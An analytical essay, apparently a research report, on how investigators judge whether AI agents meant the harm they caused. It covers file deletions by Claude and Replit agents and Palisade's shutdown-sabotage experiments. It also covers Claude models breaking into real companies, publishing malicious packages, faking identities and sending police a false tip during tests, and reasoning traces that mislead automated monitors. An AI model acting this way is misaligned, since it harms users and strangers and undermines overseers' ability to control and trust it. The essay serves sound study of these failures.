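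The path model predicts this reaction if commenters thought the deletion was unintentional. The mock jurors in the study by Nguyen and colleagues were similarly hard on the shop owner who had neglected his backups. But the developer was both the user and the victim, so anyone who wanted to blame a human had few other people to choose from. The discussion also took place on a forum for Claude users, who may prefer to think that the tool is safe when used competently.

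### Page numbers in old lecture notes

In early November, William Baude, who teaches constitutional law at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to update the page numbers in an old set of lecture notes and went to lunch. While he was out, Claude deleted his current syllabus and a year of lecture notes. Sina's *教授法学教授尝试利用Anthropic更新讲义页码，反被AI删除全年课堂笔记* (2026) reports that Claude admitted this before Baude had noticed anything. It had found one wrong page reference but had not corrected it, and it had not tried to repair the damage. It asked whether Baude could restore the files from Dropbox or wanted it to try. Baude recovered everything through Dropbox, which keeps earlier versions of files, and shared the story as a warning.

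Accounts of the agent's message differ on whether the files could still be restored. In the Polish translation in PC Format's *„Masz prawo być zły”* (2026), the agent says the files cannot be restored, but in Sina's Chinese version it says they have not been restored yet. The Chinese version fits better with the agent's question about Dropbox.

The cause is much less clear than in September. Cross notes that nobody has disclosed which Claude model Baude used or how it had access to his files, so the agent might have misread the instruction, its file tools might have had a fault, or its permissions might have been too broad. The cause matters for judging intent. If the agent deleted the notes to replace them with corrected copies and then failed to write the copies, the deletion would have been a means. If it was clearing up temporary files and its command matched too many file names, the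 loss would have been an unforeseen side effect.

There is also less evidence about whom people blamed. Sina mentions that someone asked Baude what he had told Claude to do, and he replied that the task was simply to update the page numbers. The question suggests that at least one reader wondered whether the instruction was at fault. Baude wrote in his own post that "Claude deleted" the files and offered no view about why.

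### A "rogue" agent and an accident

Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages*, which covers the November deletion, also says in its headline that Claude "accidentally deletes" the files and calls it a "humbled agent". "Rogue" can be consistent with "accidentally" if it only means out of control. But many readers will take a rogue agent to be one that defies its user, and "humbled" fits that reading better. The available facts don't support defiance, and they don't firmly support "accidentally" either, since that was how the agent itself described the deletion.

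The headline *Чикагский профессор рассказал, как его подставила нейросеть Claude* (Карпенко, 2026) uses the Russian verb *подставила*, which can mean either that Claude set the professor up or only that it got him into trouble. The article itself is neutral.

Coverage of the September deletion was just as mixed. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* has "allegedly" in its headline, but it begins with agents that hacked other companies' websites and then describes this one as "going rogue on your own files". The agent did break the instruction to leave the originals alone, but if the developer's account is right, it did so by mistake, rather than in defiance, while trying to rebuild the copy as asked.

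Other outlets did not use the word. SC Media UK mentioned the mishandled links in its headline. In *Un agent IA Claude Code aurait supprimé en seulement 103 secondes*, the French site Developpez.com used a verb form ("aurait supprimé") that marks the deletion as reported, not established, and blamed an error in the script the agent had written. Readers learn more about what happened from this wording and can decide for themselves what to call it.

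Tom's Hardware describes such accidents in different terms. In its article *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup*, the agent's reply was "Sorry, typo". The headline of *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* uses a violent verb but also gives a possible technical cause, an automatic switch to a different model. Of the three accidents, the outlet used "rogue" for the one whose cause is still unknown.

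Companies also choose how to describe accidents. In July 2026, Thibault Sottiaux described what OpenAI had found after a handful of reports that its GPT-5.6 model had unexpectedly deleted files (quoted in Willison, 2026). The deletions happened most often when users had given the agent full access without a sandbox or automatic review. The model would try to change the setting that stores the location of the user's home directory so that it pointed to a temporary folder, but would then delete the home directory instead. Sottiaux called this an "honest mistake", while Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, called it a bug. The choice of words matters because people excuse an honest mistake but expect the company to fix a bug. The investigation is good evidence of the sequence of commands, but not of whether it makes sense to call the model "honest".

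The label "autonomous robots" raised blame in Dawtry and Callan's experiments, so "rogue" could plausibly do the same. Researchers could easily test this by giving two groups the same report of the November deletion, with the word "rogue" included for only one group, and asking both whether the agent deleted the files intentionally.

### What a confession is worth

Tom's Hardware also quotes Claude telling Baude, "I deleted your files through my own carelessness." From a human assistant, this would be strong evidence of carelessness, because people can usually remember some of what they were doing and have reasons not to admit fault falsely. Neither reason applies well to a language model.

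A language model writes a reply piece by piece, each a likely continuation of the conversation so far. When a user asks why it deleted something, the conversation contains the commands it ran, the results, any reasoning it wrote down and the user's complaint, but no record of the internal computation that produced the command. The model can infer a likely cause from the log, as a human colleague could, but this is different from remembering a moment of carelessness. Developers also train these models partly on people's ratings of their replies, and people tend to like replies that accept fault and sympathise. We should therefore expect an apology whether the real cause was a skipped check, a faulty tool or a badly set permission, so the apology doesn't help us tell which one it was.

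Models also give wrong accounts of much simpler things. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how a Claude model added 36 and 59. One internal pathway estimated the answer while another worked out its last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described the standard method of carrying the one.

In Baude's case, the agent's first message called the deletion accidental. Its message about carelessness begins "You're right to be angry", which suggests that it came later and answered a complaint. The agent thus seems to have moved from claiming roughly no fault to admitting something like negligence. That change may have had more to do with the tone of the conversation than with anything the agent had found out.

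The best-known earlier confession came from a coding agent made by the company Replit. In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with the agent and had told it to make no further changes without permission. It deleted his live database, which held records on more than a thousand executives and companies. When asked to explain, the agent wrote that it had "panicked". It also told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data by rolling the database back, but he tried and it worked. Many news reports repeated the claim about panic, although it came from the same agent that had been wrong about the rollback and there was no comparable way to check it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable, and the company began separating test databases from live ones, which made sense whether or not anything like panic had occurred.

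Some agents' confessions are inconsistent about what was at fault. Saw_Moe, a user of Google's developer forum, posted one in which Claude first took the blame for mistakenly running a command that deleted a week's work, then wrote that the command "went rogue", as if it had misbehaved by itself.

A confession is more useful when it includes something other people can check. Willison (2025) quotes Claude's explanation of how Claude Code had deleted most of the files on a user's Mac. Claude had read the user's log and found a command to delete three project folders and "~/", which stands for the user's home directory. Anyone who knows the notation can confirm what the command would do. Claude added that the agent had included the last item "accidentally", but no one can confirm that from the command, because it would look the same if the agent had included the item on purpose.

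The September message, "I broke something", was better supported than most, because the developer could confirm all of it by looking at the disk. It also seems to have shifted little blame onto the agent, since commenters found it funny and still criticised the developer. But this was only one discussion, and people who have never used such a tool might react differently to an apology.

### From one AI to all of them

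News reports tend to treat an accident as evidence about AI agents in general. TechRadar called the September deletion a "terrifying warning about AI agents", and InternetUA introduced it with warnings about human extinction. Cross described the September and November deletions and a third case as a "consistent failure mode", although the cause of the November deletion is unknown.

Psychologists call it "moral spillover" when attitudes toward one individual spread to others. *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2025) tested whether this happens with AI. In the first experiment, 720 people in the United States read about an office assistant, either a human or a chatbot. In one version, the assistant deliberately downloads malicious software so that it can use the damage as an excuse for falling behind. This disrupts its colleagues' work and gets many employees scolded. In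 the other version, it follows standard procedure to download software it needs. Participants then rated how likely the assistant, and assistants of the same kind in general, were to act morally or immorally, and how much moral concern they deserved.

After reading about the sabotage, participants expected more immoral behaviour and less moral behaviour from the assistant, and thought it deserved less concern. Their views of assistants in general changed in the same three ways. This spillover did not differ significantly between chatbots and humans.

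In the second experiment, with 684 people, the assistant was named Ezal and described simply as an AI or a human. Participants rated AIs in general and humans in general. The AI's sabotage still worsened attitudes to all AIs, but this time the human's sabotage did not worsen attitudes to all humans. Harsher judgment of the AI saboteur doesn't explain the difference, because participants judged it less harshly than the human one. In the first experiment, people had judged the chatbot more harshly than the human assistant.

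Manoli and colleagues call this a double standard and suggest that people see AIs as an outgroup whose members are all alike. That may be part of the explanation, but people also know far more about humans than about AI. One dishonest office worker barely changes their view of humanity, while many of them have little other experience of AI to weigh against one bad example. Generalising can be reasonable, because thousands of agents may run on the same model, so a fault in one is better evidence about the others than one person's dishonesty is about a stranger. Extending the judgment to every AI system, including those built by other companies for other purposes, is less reasonable.

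The experiments also involve deliberate sabotage, and an accident might make people doubt an AI's competence without thinking it immoral. Manoli and colleagues cite work by Longoni and others that is closer to the autumn accidents. In 13 experiments with more than 3,000 people, participants read about mistakes in running government welfare programmes. A mistake by an AI lowered their opinion of other AIs more than a mistake by a human lowered their opinion of other humans. So the September deletion could plausibly have made people more wary of other coding agents even if hardly anyone thought it was intentional.

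### Whose opinions these are

Accidents are more likely to reach the news when the loss is large or the agent wrote a quotable message, so the coverage probably exaggerates how often agents confess. The ten repair tasks that went well in September would not have made a headline by themselves. Most stories also start with one person's account, which may be wrong. One developer accused Claude Code of repeatedly wiping out unsaved changes to a project and later traced the problem to a tool the developer had built and left running.

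Comments are a poor sample of opinion too. On Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, tamnd's post *Claude CLI deleted my home directory Wiped my whole Mac* linked to the Mac user's Reddit post. One commenter joked that the user must have hurt Claude in an earlier session and that Claude had seen its chance for revenge. The commenter made clear that this wasn't a serious theory, but a researcher counting statements about motives could easily record it as a belief that Claude meant to do harm. The same commenter doubted that the deletion had happened. Another comment pointed to a setting that lets Claude Code run commands without asking for permission. People who know about that setting are likely to think of the user's choices first, while people who have never heard of it may see only a machine that destroyed someone's files.

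Surveys can reach a more representative group, but asking whether AI can feel doesn't measure whether people think it has intentions. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) reports that one in five US adults surveyed in 2023 believed some AI systems were already sentient, meaning able to have experiences such as pleasure and pain. Someone who doesn't believe this could still say that an agent deleted files on purpose, just as people call a corporation's harm intentional. The survey also took place before most people had seen an AI agent work on their files, so it is a weak guide to how the public interpreted the accidents in 2026.

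## How investigators test whether an AI agent meant the harm

Investigators can test whether an AI agent meant to do damage by putting the same model back into the same situation, changing one fact and seeing whether it acts differently. Detectives can't do this with a human suspect. To choose which fact to change, investigators need a definition of intent that doesn't rely on the agent's account of itself, since an apology doesn't show whether the agent meant the damage.

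### If the harm were coming anyway

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) gave such a definition in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, and Ward and colleagues (2024) developed a version for AI systems in *The Reasons that Agents Act*. Put simply, an agent intends a result if it would have chosen differently had the result been guaranteed whatever it did. A guaranteed result gives the agent no reason to act, so if guaranteeing the result changes the agent's choice, the result must have been part of its reason.

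Suppose the agent that clears old test files from a server scores each option by the space it frees minus the effort it takes. In Case 1, the folder also holds live files, but their space doesn't count towards the task. The agent can delete the whole folder unchecked, which frees 4 units for 1 unit of effort, or check every file first, which frees the same 4 units for 3 units of effort. In Case 2, the live files occupy 8 units that do count. The agent can delete both kinds of file, which frees 12 units for 3 units of effort, or only the test files, which frees 4 units for 1 unit of effort.

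| Situation | Wider deletion | Narrower deletion | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 4 − 1 = 3 | 4 − 3 = 1 | Wider |
| Case 1, if the live files vanish anyway | 4 − 1 = 3 | 4 − 3 = 1 | Wider |
| Case 2 | 12 − 3 = 9 | 4 − 1 = 3 | Wider |
| Case 2, if the live files' space comes free anyway | 12 − 3 = 9 | 12 − 1 = 11 | Narrower |

In Case 1, the agent makes the same choice whether or not the live files are about to vanish, so losing them is a side effect. In Case 2, the agent chooses differently if the extra space is coming anyway. It deleted the live files to get their space, so losing them was a means.

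Even though the harm in Case 1 was a side effect, the agent may still have been reckless or negligent, and the calculation can't show which. The calculation also assumes that the agent gives no weight to customers. Such an agent intends to hurt them only if it gains something by doing so, but that isn't a good reason to trust it with a server.

The test is harder to apply when an agent has several reasons for acting. Suppose that deleting the live files in Case 2 would also stop a backup job that slows the server, and that the agent values this at 5 units. The wider deletion now scores 14 and the narrower one 3. If the space would be freed anyway, the scores are 14 and 11. If the backup job would stop anyway, they are 14 and 8. The agent still chooses the wider deletion in both cases, even though it wants both results. It switches to the narrower deletion only if both results would happen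 anyway, because that deletion then scores 16. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore allow the test to guarantee several results together.

Whether an agent meant the harm also depends on how investigators describe the result. An agent that copies a company's customer records to search them for a password intends to obtain the records, but not to cause the customers' loss of privacy, since it would act the same way if their privacy were already gone. Investigators therefore have to specify which result they are asking about.

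Nobody has a list of a language model's scores, but Ward and colleagues showed that their definition can still be used to infer a model's intentions from its behaviour. Investigators of real incidents do something similar when they edit a situation and run the model again.

### The argument about shutdown

In 2025, two groups of researchers disagreed about how to interpret one such behaviour. Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, gave models maths problems and warned them partway through that their computer was about to shut down. Some models disabled the shutdown script and kept working. OpenAI's o3 did so in 79 of 100 runs without an instruction to allow the shutdown, and in 7 of 100 runs with one. Many readers interpreted this as self-preservation.

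Two researchers at Google DeepMind, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), examined the same set-up in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*. They suspected that the models had received two conflicting instructions, to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, and had to guess which mattered more. When the researchers told the models that allowing the shutdown took priority, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini stopped resisting. The models also always complied when the researchers removed the conflict by asking them to shut down after finishing.

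The experiment without a conflict is more informative than the one with a clear order, because a forceful enough order could make models obey even if they had a real preference for staying switched on. Removing the conflict comes close to applying the counterfactual definition. Staying on had helped the models finish the problems, and once the problems were finished, they no longer resisted. By that definition, they did intend to prevent the shutdown, but as a means of completing the task, not to survive.

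*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield and colleagues, 2025) was written largely by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. It compares research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that developers don't want, with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes sign language. Herbert Terrace at first thought that his chimpanzee Nim was forming sentences, but after reviewing the videotapes he concluded that Nim was mostly responding to cues from his teachers. Summerfield and colleagues think that AI researchers risk similar mistakes by relying on striking anecdotes, leaving out control conditions and describing models' behavior in terms of wants and beliefs without a theory to justify it.

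In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), Palisade's Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish addressed the point about ambiguity by testing more models with explicit instructions not to interfere. Some still sabotaged the shutdown, in up to 97% of runs in one set-up. Clearer and stronger wording affected how often models did this, as Rajamanoharan and Nanda had found, and so did wording that evoked self-preservation. Models were less likely to obey when the instruction was in the system prompt, which is surprising because the system prompt holds a developer's standing instructions, and these usually outrank a user's.

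These results show that unclear instructions can't explain every case of resistance. A desire to survive could explain the remaining cases, but so could a tendency to put finishing the task above an explicit instruction. That tendency is still a fault, because developers need agents to stop when told to.

The comparison with apes is also limited because Terrace could not return Nim to the same moment a hundred times with a different teacher in the room, whereas AI researchers can easily do the equivalent. The critique is strongest where they haven't run such tests.

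### Three break-ins during safety tests

In July 2026, Anthropic searched 141,006 runs of its cybersecurity tests for signs that Claude models had reached the internet (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). Each test was a "capture the flag" exercise, in which a model must break into a machine belonging to a fictional organisation and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The prompts said that the models had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the tests.

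Claude Opus 4.7 could not find the flag on its intended target. It then found a real company with a similar name, broke into that company's systems and took user data. Claude Mythos 5, a more powerful model, published a malicious software package on a public repository to try to get the fictional target to install it. Fifteen outside systems ran the package, and the model used access it gained from one of them to enter a security company's database. An internal research model lost contact with its target, attacked an unrelated company and stopped when it identified the company as real.

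Under the counterfactual definition, some of these harms were means and one was a side effect. Opus 4.7 broke into the real company to look for the flag. It would have had no reason to break in if it had been about to get the flag anyway, so the intrusion was a means. Mythos 5 was waiting for the fictional target to install its package, and outside systems ran the package as a side effect. Mythos 5's use of the resulting access was a means. These intrusions were therefore goal-directed misbehaviour, although the goal came from the test. They were also scoping failures, because none of the prompts said which systems the model could attack.

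In July, Anthropic judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models. The models had been given a false description of their surroundings, and Anthropic thought they were arguably reasonable to treat what they found as part of a simulation. Anthropic was also encouraged that the newest model had stopped on its own.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published at the end of August, still partly blamed the test set-up, but also blamed two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

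### Editing the transcript and running it again

In September, Anthropic published a much longer assessment and withdrew its claim about what the models had believed, saying it had been a mistake to base that claim on what they wrote about their situation. It named two problems: "biased reasoning", meaning the models interpreted evidence in whatever way justified continuing, and "recklessness", meaning they kept trying to solve the task even when this could cause harm.

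The main new evidence came from rerunning incidents. The researchers cut off an incident's transcript shortly before a harmful step, edited what the model had just seen, and had the model continue from there many times. The table shows how often the models took the harmful step.

| Model | What the researchers added | Reruns that went ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Nothing | About 45% |
| Mythos 5 | Stronger signs that the internet was real | About 45% |
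| Mythos 5 | A flat statement that the system was real | 0% |
| Opus 4.7 | Nothing | 69% |
| Opus 4.7 | Stronger signs that the company was real | 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice that access was not permitted | 23% |
| Opus 4.7 | A message from the operator forbidding access | 0% |

Mythos 5 had justified its actions by writing that everything around it was simulated. If its choice had depended on that belief, weakening the belief should have changed the choice. When the signs that the target was real were stronger, Mythos 5 wrote that it might be real in about 88% of reruns, up from 11%, but it went ahead just as often. This is the best evidence that its claim about a simulation was more of an excuse than a reason.

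The effect of the flat statement complicates that reading. It stopped the model from publishing the package by its original route in every rerun, and in 22% of them the model looked for a simulated place to publish it instead. A model that aimed to harm strangers would not have behaved this way. Mythos 5 seems to have been willing to run a serious risk of harming real people but unwilling to go ahead once there was no doubt that it would harm them, which is close to the legal idea of recklessness.

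Opus 4.7 had already written that its target was a real company, so further signs of this made no difference. A notice about permission did, and only 23% of reruns continued after it. Most of those only read pages or data and did not try to change anything or get past a barrier. The model raised the question of permission unprompted in only 1.5% of reruns. The figures of 69%, 67% and 23% are consistent with groups of 48 reruns, which are too small for the gap between 69% and 67% to be meaningful but large enough to take the fall to 23% seriously.

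These edits tested whether the models' choices depended on what was real and what was allowed, which matters more for recklessness than for intent. None of them applied the counterfactual definition, because none made the harm inevitable. To test intent, the researchers could have handed the model the flag just before the break-in and checked whether it still broke in.

Investigators came closest to testing intent when they reran the internal research model with instructions that it could end a broken task without penalty. It gave up every time within four turns of finding that its target had gone. So it seems to have attacked strangers because it had no other way to finish, rather than to get anything from them. Anthropic likewise found no sign of goals beyond the assigned task in any of the incidents. It uses a separate term, "agentic misalignment", for what it describes as a model pursuing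 a motivation of its own against a user's instructions, for example by protecting another model.

The reruns also undermined the encouraging part of July's account, that the internal research model had stopped its attack. When rerun from the point where it had originally stopped, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. From the original transcript alone, investigators would have credited it with restraint it rarely showed. Summerfield and colleagues' warning about anecdotes also applies to reassuring ones.

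### Reminders that wear off

Another set of reruns casts doubt on whether "intent" is the right word. The researchers reminded Mythos 5 that only the systems named in its task were in scope. It stopped at once in 90% of reruns when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but it stopped in only 40% when it had taken three more turns since the reminder. Without a reminder, it never stopped.

People rarely obey a rule for a minute and then forget it, whether they respect the rule or have decided to break it. In Bratman's account of intention, a plan stays fairly stable while someone adjusts their actions to it. Mythos 5 kept to its plan for hours, through many failed attempts, but how well it respected the scope depended heavily on how recently someone had mentioned the scope. Anthropic suspects a kind of momentum, in which a model's own recent actions make it more likely to continue.

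Momentum could also distort the reruns, because each one started from a transcript already full of the model's earlier steps towards an attack. Anthropic accepts that some of the misbehaviour may continue that pattern. To see how models behave without such a history, its researchers also built simulated tests from scratch. In these tests, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1, both newer models. An automated tester tried to provoke bad behaviour throughout, so these rates are probably higher than a fixed test would give.

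### Poor limits or a poor model

Several facts about the July incidents point to the limits people had set. The prompts gave false information about the internet and no list of permitted targets, and one fictional target had almost the same name as a real company. A fourth incident, which Anthropic found in August, is an even clearer example. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but the command for doing so didn't work. It tried to abandon the task seven more times during the run, and between those attempts it broke into a stranger's machine.

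Under Anthropic's new rules, testers should list what is in and out of scope in every prompt, and phrase the boundaries as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims ("You do not have internet access"). If somebody has left the connection open, the claim is false and gives the model a reason to think that whatever it reaches must be fake, but the instruction still applies.

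Comparing models is a good way to find out how much the limits explain, since every model in a rerun faces the same ones. At the point where Mythos 5 committed to publishing the malicious package, it held back in about 23% of reruns, while Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 held back every time. The prompt and the open connection were the same, so something about Mythos 5 must account for the difference. But Opus 5 almost never held back at the point where the internal research model had begun attacking its neighbours, so being safer than another model in one situation evidently doesn't make a model safer in the next.

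Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that AISI had deliberately given the models internet access for a cybersecurity test, so an accidental connection, the most obvious excuse, can't account for what followed. In nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. In the worst, it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer into accepting it. The code was not accepted, and AISI found no resulting harm. AISI had also switched off some safeguards, and Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026) quotes AISI as acknowledging that its design choices had to some degree "enabled the behaviour".

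Enabling a behaviour is different from causing it. An open door enables a burglary, and whoever left it open may deserve some blame, but the open door doesn't explain why one visitor walks in and another doesn't.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) covers smaller incidents with minimal effects, some on websites run by US government agencies. In some of them, Claude models got around restrictions on data or on their own tools. Poor limits explain these cases less well, because a limit existed and the model worked around it. The model still may not have broken an instruction, since an agent can't always infer from a technical barrier what its user wants.

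The best-known of these incidents is harder to classify. Anthropic had set Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, to invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. On 18 July, it reached a page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and sent the police a made-up tip. It claimed that it might have seen someone who matched the description, but the page contained no description. The police system marked the tip as spam. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the instructions forbade logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but they "did not rule out form submissions".

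The model had set itself the task of filling in the form, and misleading the police did nothing for that task. It would presumably have sent its false tip even if another one had been about to reach the police anyway. Under the definition, any harm to the investigation was therefore a side effect. The gap in the instructions explains why the model submitted a form at all, but not why it invented a witness, which most people would avoid doing even without a rule against it. The most likely explanation is that the model treated the page as a practice exercise and the text as filler, which would make this closer to negligence than to deceit. The reports don't settle this, because none of them includes a rerun in which the model is first told that a police officer will read the tip.

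Philadelphia police were angry at the company and called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) also describes US authorities criticising Anthropic for the delay. The delay was a human failure regardless of what the model was trying to do.

A fault in a model can result from a human decision. While training Mythos 5, Anthropic made one version with exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible, and one without. It released the one without, partly because employees found it more usable, and now calls leaving the exercises out a mistake. In a later experiment, a version trained with a wider set of such exercises averaged 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where 1 is best, while the released model averaged 4.1. Both the model and the company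 can therefore be at fault, a possibility people usually miss when they choose between blaming a bad agent and blaming bad instructions.

### What a reasoning trace adds

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, in text that investigators call a reasoning trace or chain of thought. Unlike a confession, a trace predates any complaint, and it often records what the model had noticed. Opus 4.7's trace refers to "real app users", which rules out the explanation that it thought the company was fake. Investigators also use traces to decide what to test. For example, Mythos 5's remarks about a simulation led investigators to vary how real the internet looked.

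A trace can still give the wrong reason for a model's answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints about the answer to test questions and looked at cases where the hint changed a model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these traces and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%, while most of the traces explained the answer in some other way.

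Mythos 5's trace was misleading in a different way. In it, the model considered whether the systems it was acting on were real, but kept reaching the convenient answer that they were simulated. Early in the run, it wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", then concluded that the internet was simulated. When Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence from the run on its own, the copies classified 79% of it as coming from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly labelled incoming evidence as real for only 1% of its actions.

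Anthropic treats that gap as a sign of bias, and bias probably explains some of it. But the separate copies were not given the prompt, which falsely stated that there was no internet access. A model that relied on its prompt had a legitimate reason to interpret ambiguous evidence as simulated, so the comparison exaggerates the bias. A fairer comparison would give the copies the same false statement along with each piece of evidence. The internal research model showed a smaller gap of the same kind, 66% versus 31%.

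Anthropic also paused the transcript at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it committed to publishing the package, it acknowledged that they might in about 88% of its answers. By the time it published, it almost never did, although there was more evidence by then that the internet was real. If the early answers were honest, the model knew of the risk when it committed to publishing and reasoned its way out of that belief afterwards. An investigator who looked only at the moment of publication would wrongly conclude that the model had made an honest mistake.

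Such answers change easily, though. In a different experiment, the researchers asked a similar question just before the model committed to its plan, and only 10% of answers acknowledged a possible effect. The wording or the exact moment must matter a great deal. The supposed audience matters too. Mythos 5 admitted possible harm in 13% of answers under ordinary conditions and in 27% when the question came as a private note that its operators would not read. When it admitted some chance of harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or cut back in 7%. At least some of these answers can't be honest reports of a stable belief.

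Researchers can try to look beyond what a model writes by examining its internal activity. One of Anthropic's tools translates that activity into sentences. It produced signs of "this is real" at 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 described its surroundings as simulated in its trace. The tool can make things up, and Anthropic treats the result as only weakly suggestive that the model believed its surroundings were real. Some of the tool's descriptions of the model "building a justification" may only reflect the fact that the model was writing an argument.

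Misleading traces also make the automated monitors that read them less reliable. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the trace led it to conclude that nothing real was at stake. When the researchers removed the trace and left only the actions and their results, it flagged about half. A human investigator could do the same by judging the actions before reading the explanation.

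Training can further weaken reasoning traces as evidence of intent. If developers reward or punish what a model writes in its reasoning, the model may learn to hide the reasoning they dislike. Anthropic tries to avoid such rewards and penalties but disclosed in August that it had accidentally applied them in some training runs.

Intent is hardest to judge in simulations. In every harmful run of Anthropic's replications, the model stated that its surroundings, or at least the people in them, were fake, which was true. Investigators can dismiss such behaviour as harmless play, or worry that the same model would write the same sentence on the real internet, as Mythos 5 had done. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. A year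 earlier, Summerfield and colleagues, also at AISI, had warned against reading too much into what models do in artificial tests.

Both pieces of advice can be right. Järviniemi and colleagues rebuilt the original test and found that Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They found similar results in other companies' models. This is the sort of controlled comparison Summerfield and colleagues asked for, and it supports a claim about recklessness without assumptions about what the model secretly wanted.

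### Who does the checking

Anthropic designed the models, ran most of the tests, chose which transcripts to study and wrote the assessments. It relied heavily on AI models to classify the results, and its staff could not check every classification by hand. Its September conclusions were harsher on its models than its July conclusions, which counts in its favour, but a company has good reasons to prefer criticism of faults that its next model has already reduced.

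AISI's investigation is independent of Anthropic but not of the incident, which happened in AISI's own test. Järviniemi and colleagues examined only the model's contribution, while separate work at AISI dealt with security. That division is sensible, but a reader who sees only the Järviniemi paper will come away thinking mostly about the model.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. They carried out the review for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities and behaviour. They tended to agree with the claim, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm. They thought Anthropic's evidence was "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".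 They worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions.

The investigation of the break-ins is separate from that review. Anthropic signed an agreement that, for an initial eight weeks, gives METR access to transcripts from before and after the incidents and lets employees share confidential information with it. The wider set of transcripts is especially useful for judging intent because investigators could see how often the same models had a similar opportunity and didn't take it.

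## How incident records and reporting rules classify intent

Few accidents get the kind of investigation that Anthropic and AISI carried out. For most, the lasting record is a short entry in a public database. Editors write these entries from news reports, and researchers later count them. Some entries include a label for intent, based on much less evidence than rerunning the model would provide.

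### The AI Incident Database

The AI Incident Database collects public reports of harm involving AI and groups reports of the same event into one incident. By March 2026 it held 1,366 incidents and 5,499 reports, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026).

An editor who adds an incident to the AI Incident Database fills in a title, a date, a short description, the alleged developer and deployer, the harmed parties and the systems involved. None of these fields is for intent. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) tells editors to leave "speculative motives" out of the description and usually to omit their own interpretation of intent. An event qualifies as an incident whether the harm was accidental, negligent or malicious, as long as it probably wouldn't have happened in much the same way without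 the AI system. This policy suits a database that records allegations without investigating them. For agents, the guide recommends describing the authority the agent exercised, such as deleting files.

The guide also offers three optional ways of looking at an incident. "Misuse" means a person or organisation intentionally used AI to cause harm. "Failure" means a system did something harmful that went against its task or reasonable expectations. "Security" covers attackers who exploit a system and systems with unsafe permissions. An incident can fit more than one of these, but only misuse and attacks involve intent, which is always a person's. An agent that broke into a company to finish its task would most naturally count as a failure, as would one that deleted the wrong folder by mistake.

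Researchers can add their own classifications to the AI Incident Database. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, annotated nearly 300 incidents before ending the work in 2024. Two people classified each incident independently. The database's *CSETv1 Charts* show no classification of intent, but CSET's *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* classifies harm by design, misuse and attacks on AI systems as intentional, and AI failures as unintentional. An agent's break-in would presumably count as an AI failure, and so as unintentional, even if the agent had planned it.

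### The MIT labels

The labels that do cover intent come from the MIT AI Risk Repository. In *The AI risk repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) collected 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks and classified each by who causes it, whether it is intentional and when it occurs. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* defines an intentional risk as one due to "an expected outcome from pursuing a goal" and an unintentional risk as one due to an unexpected outcome. The label "Other" covers risks whose intent is unclear.

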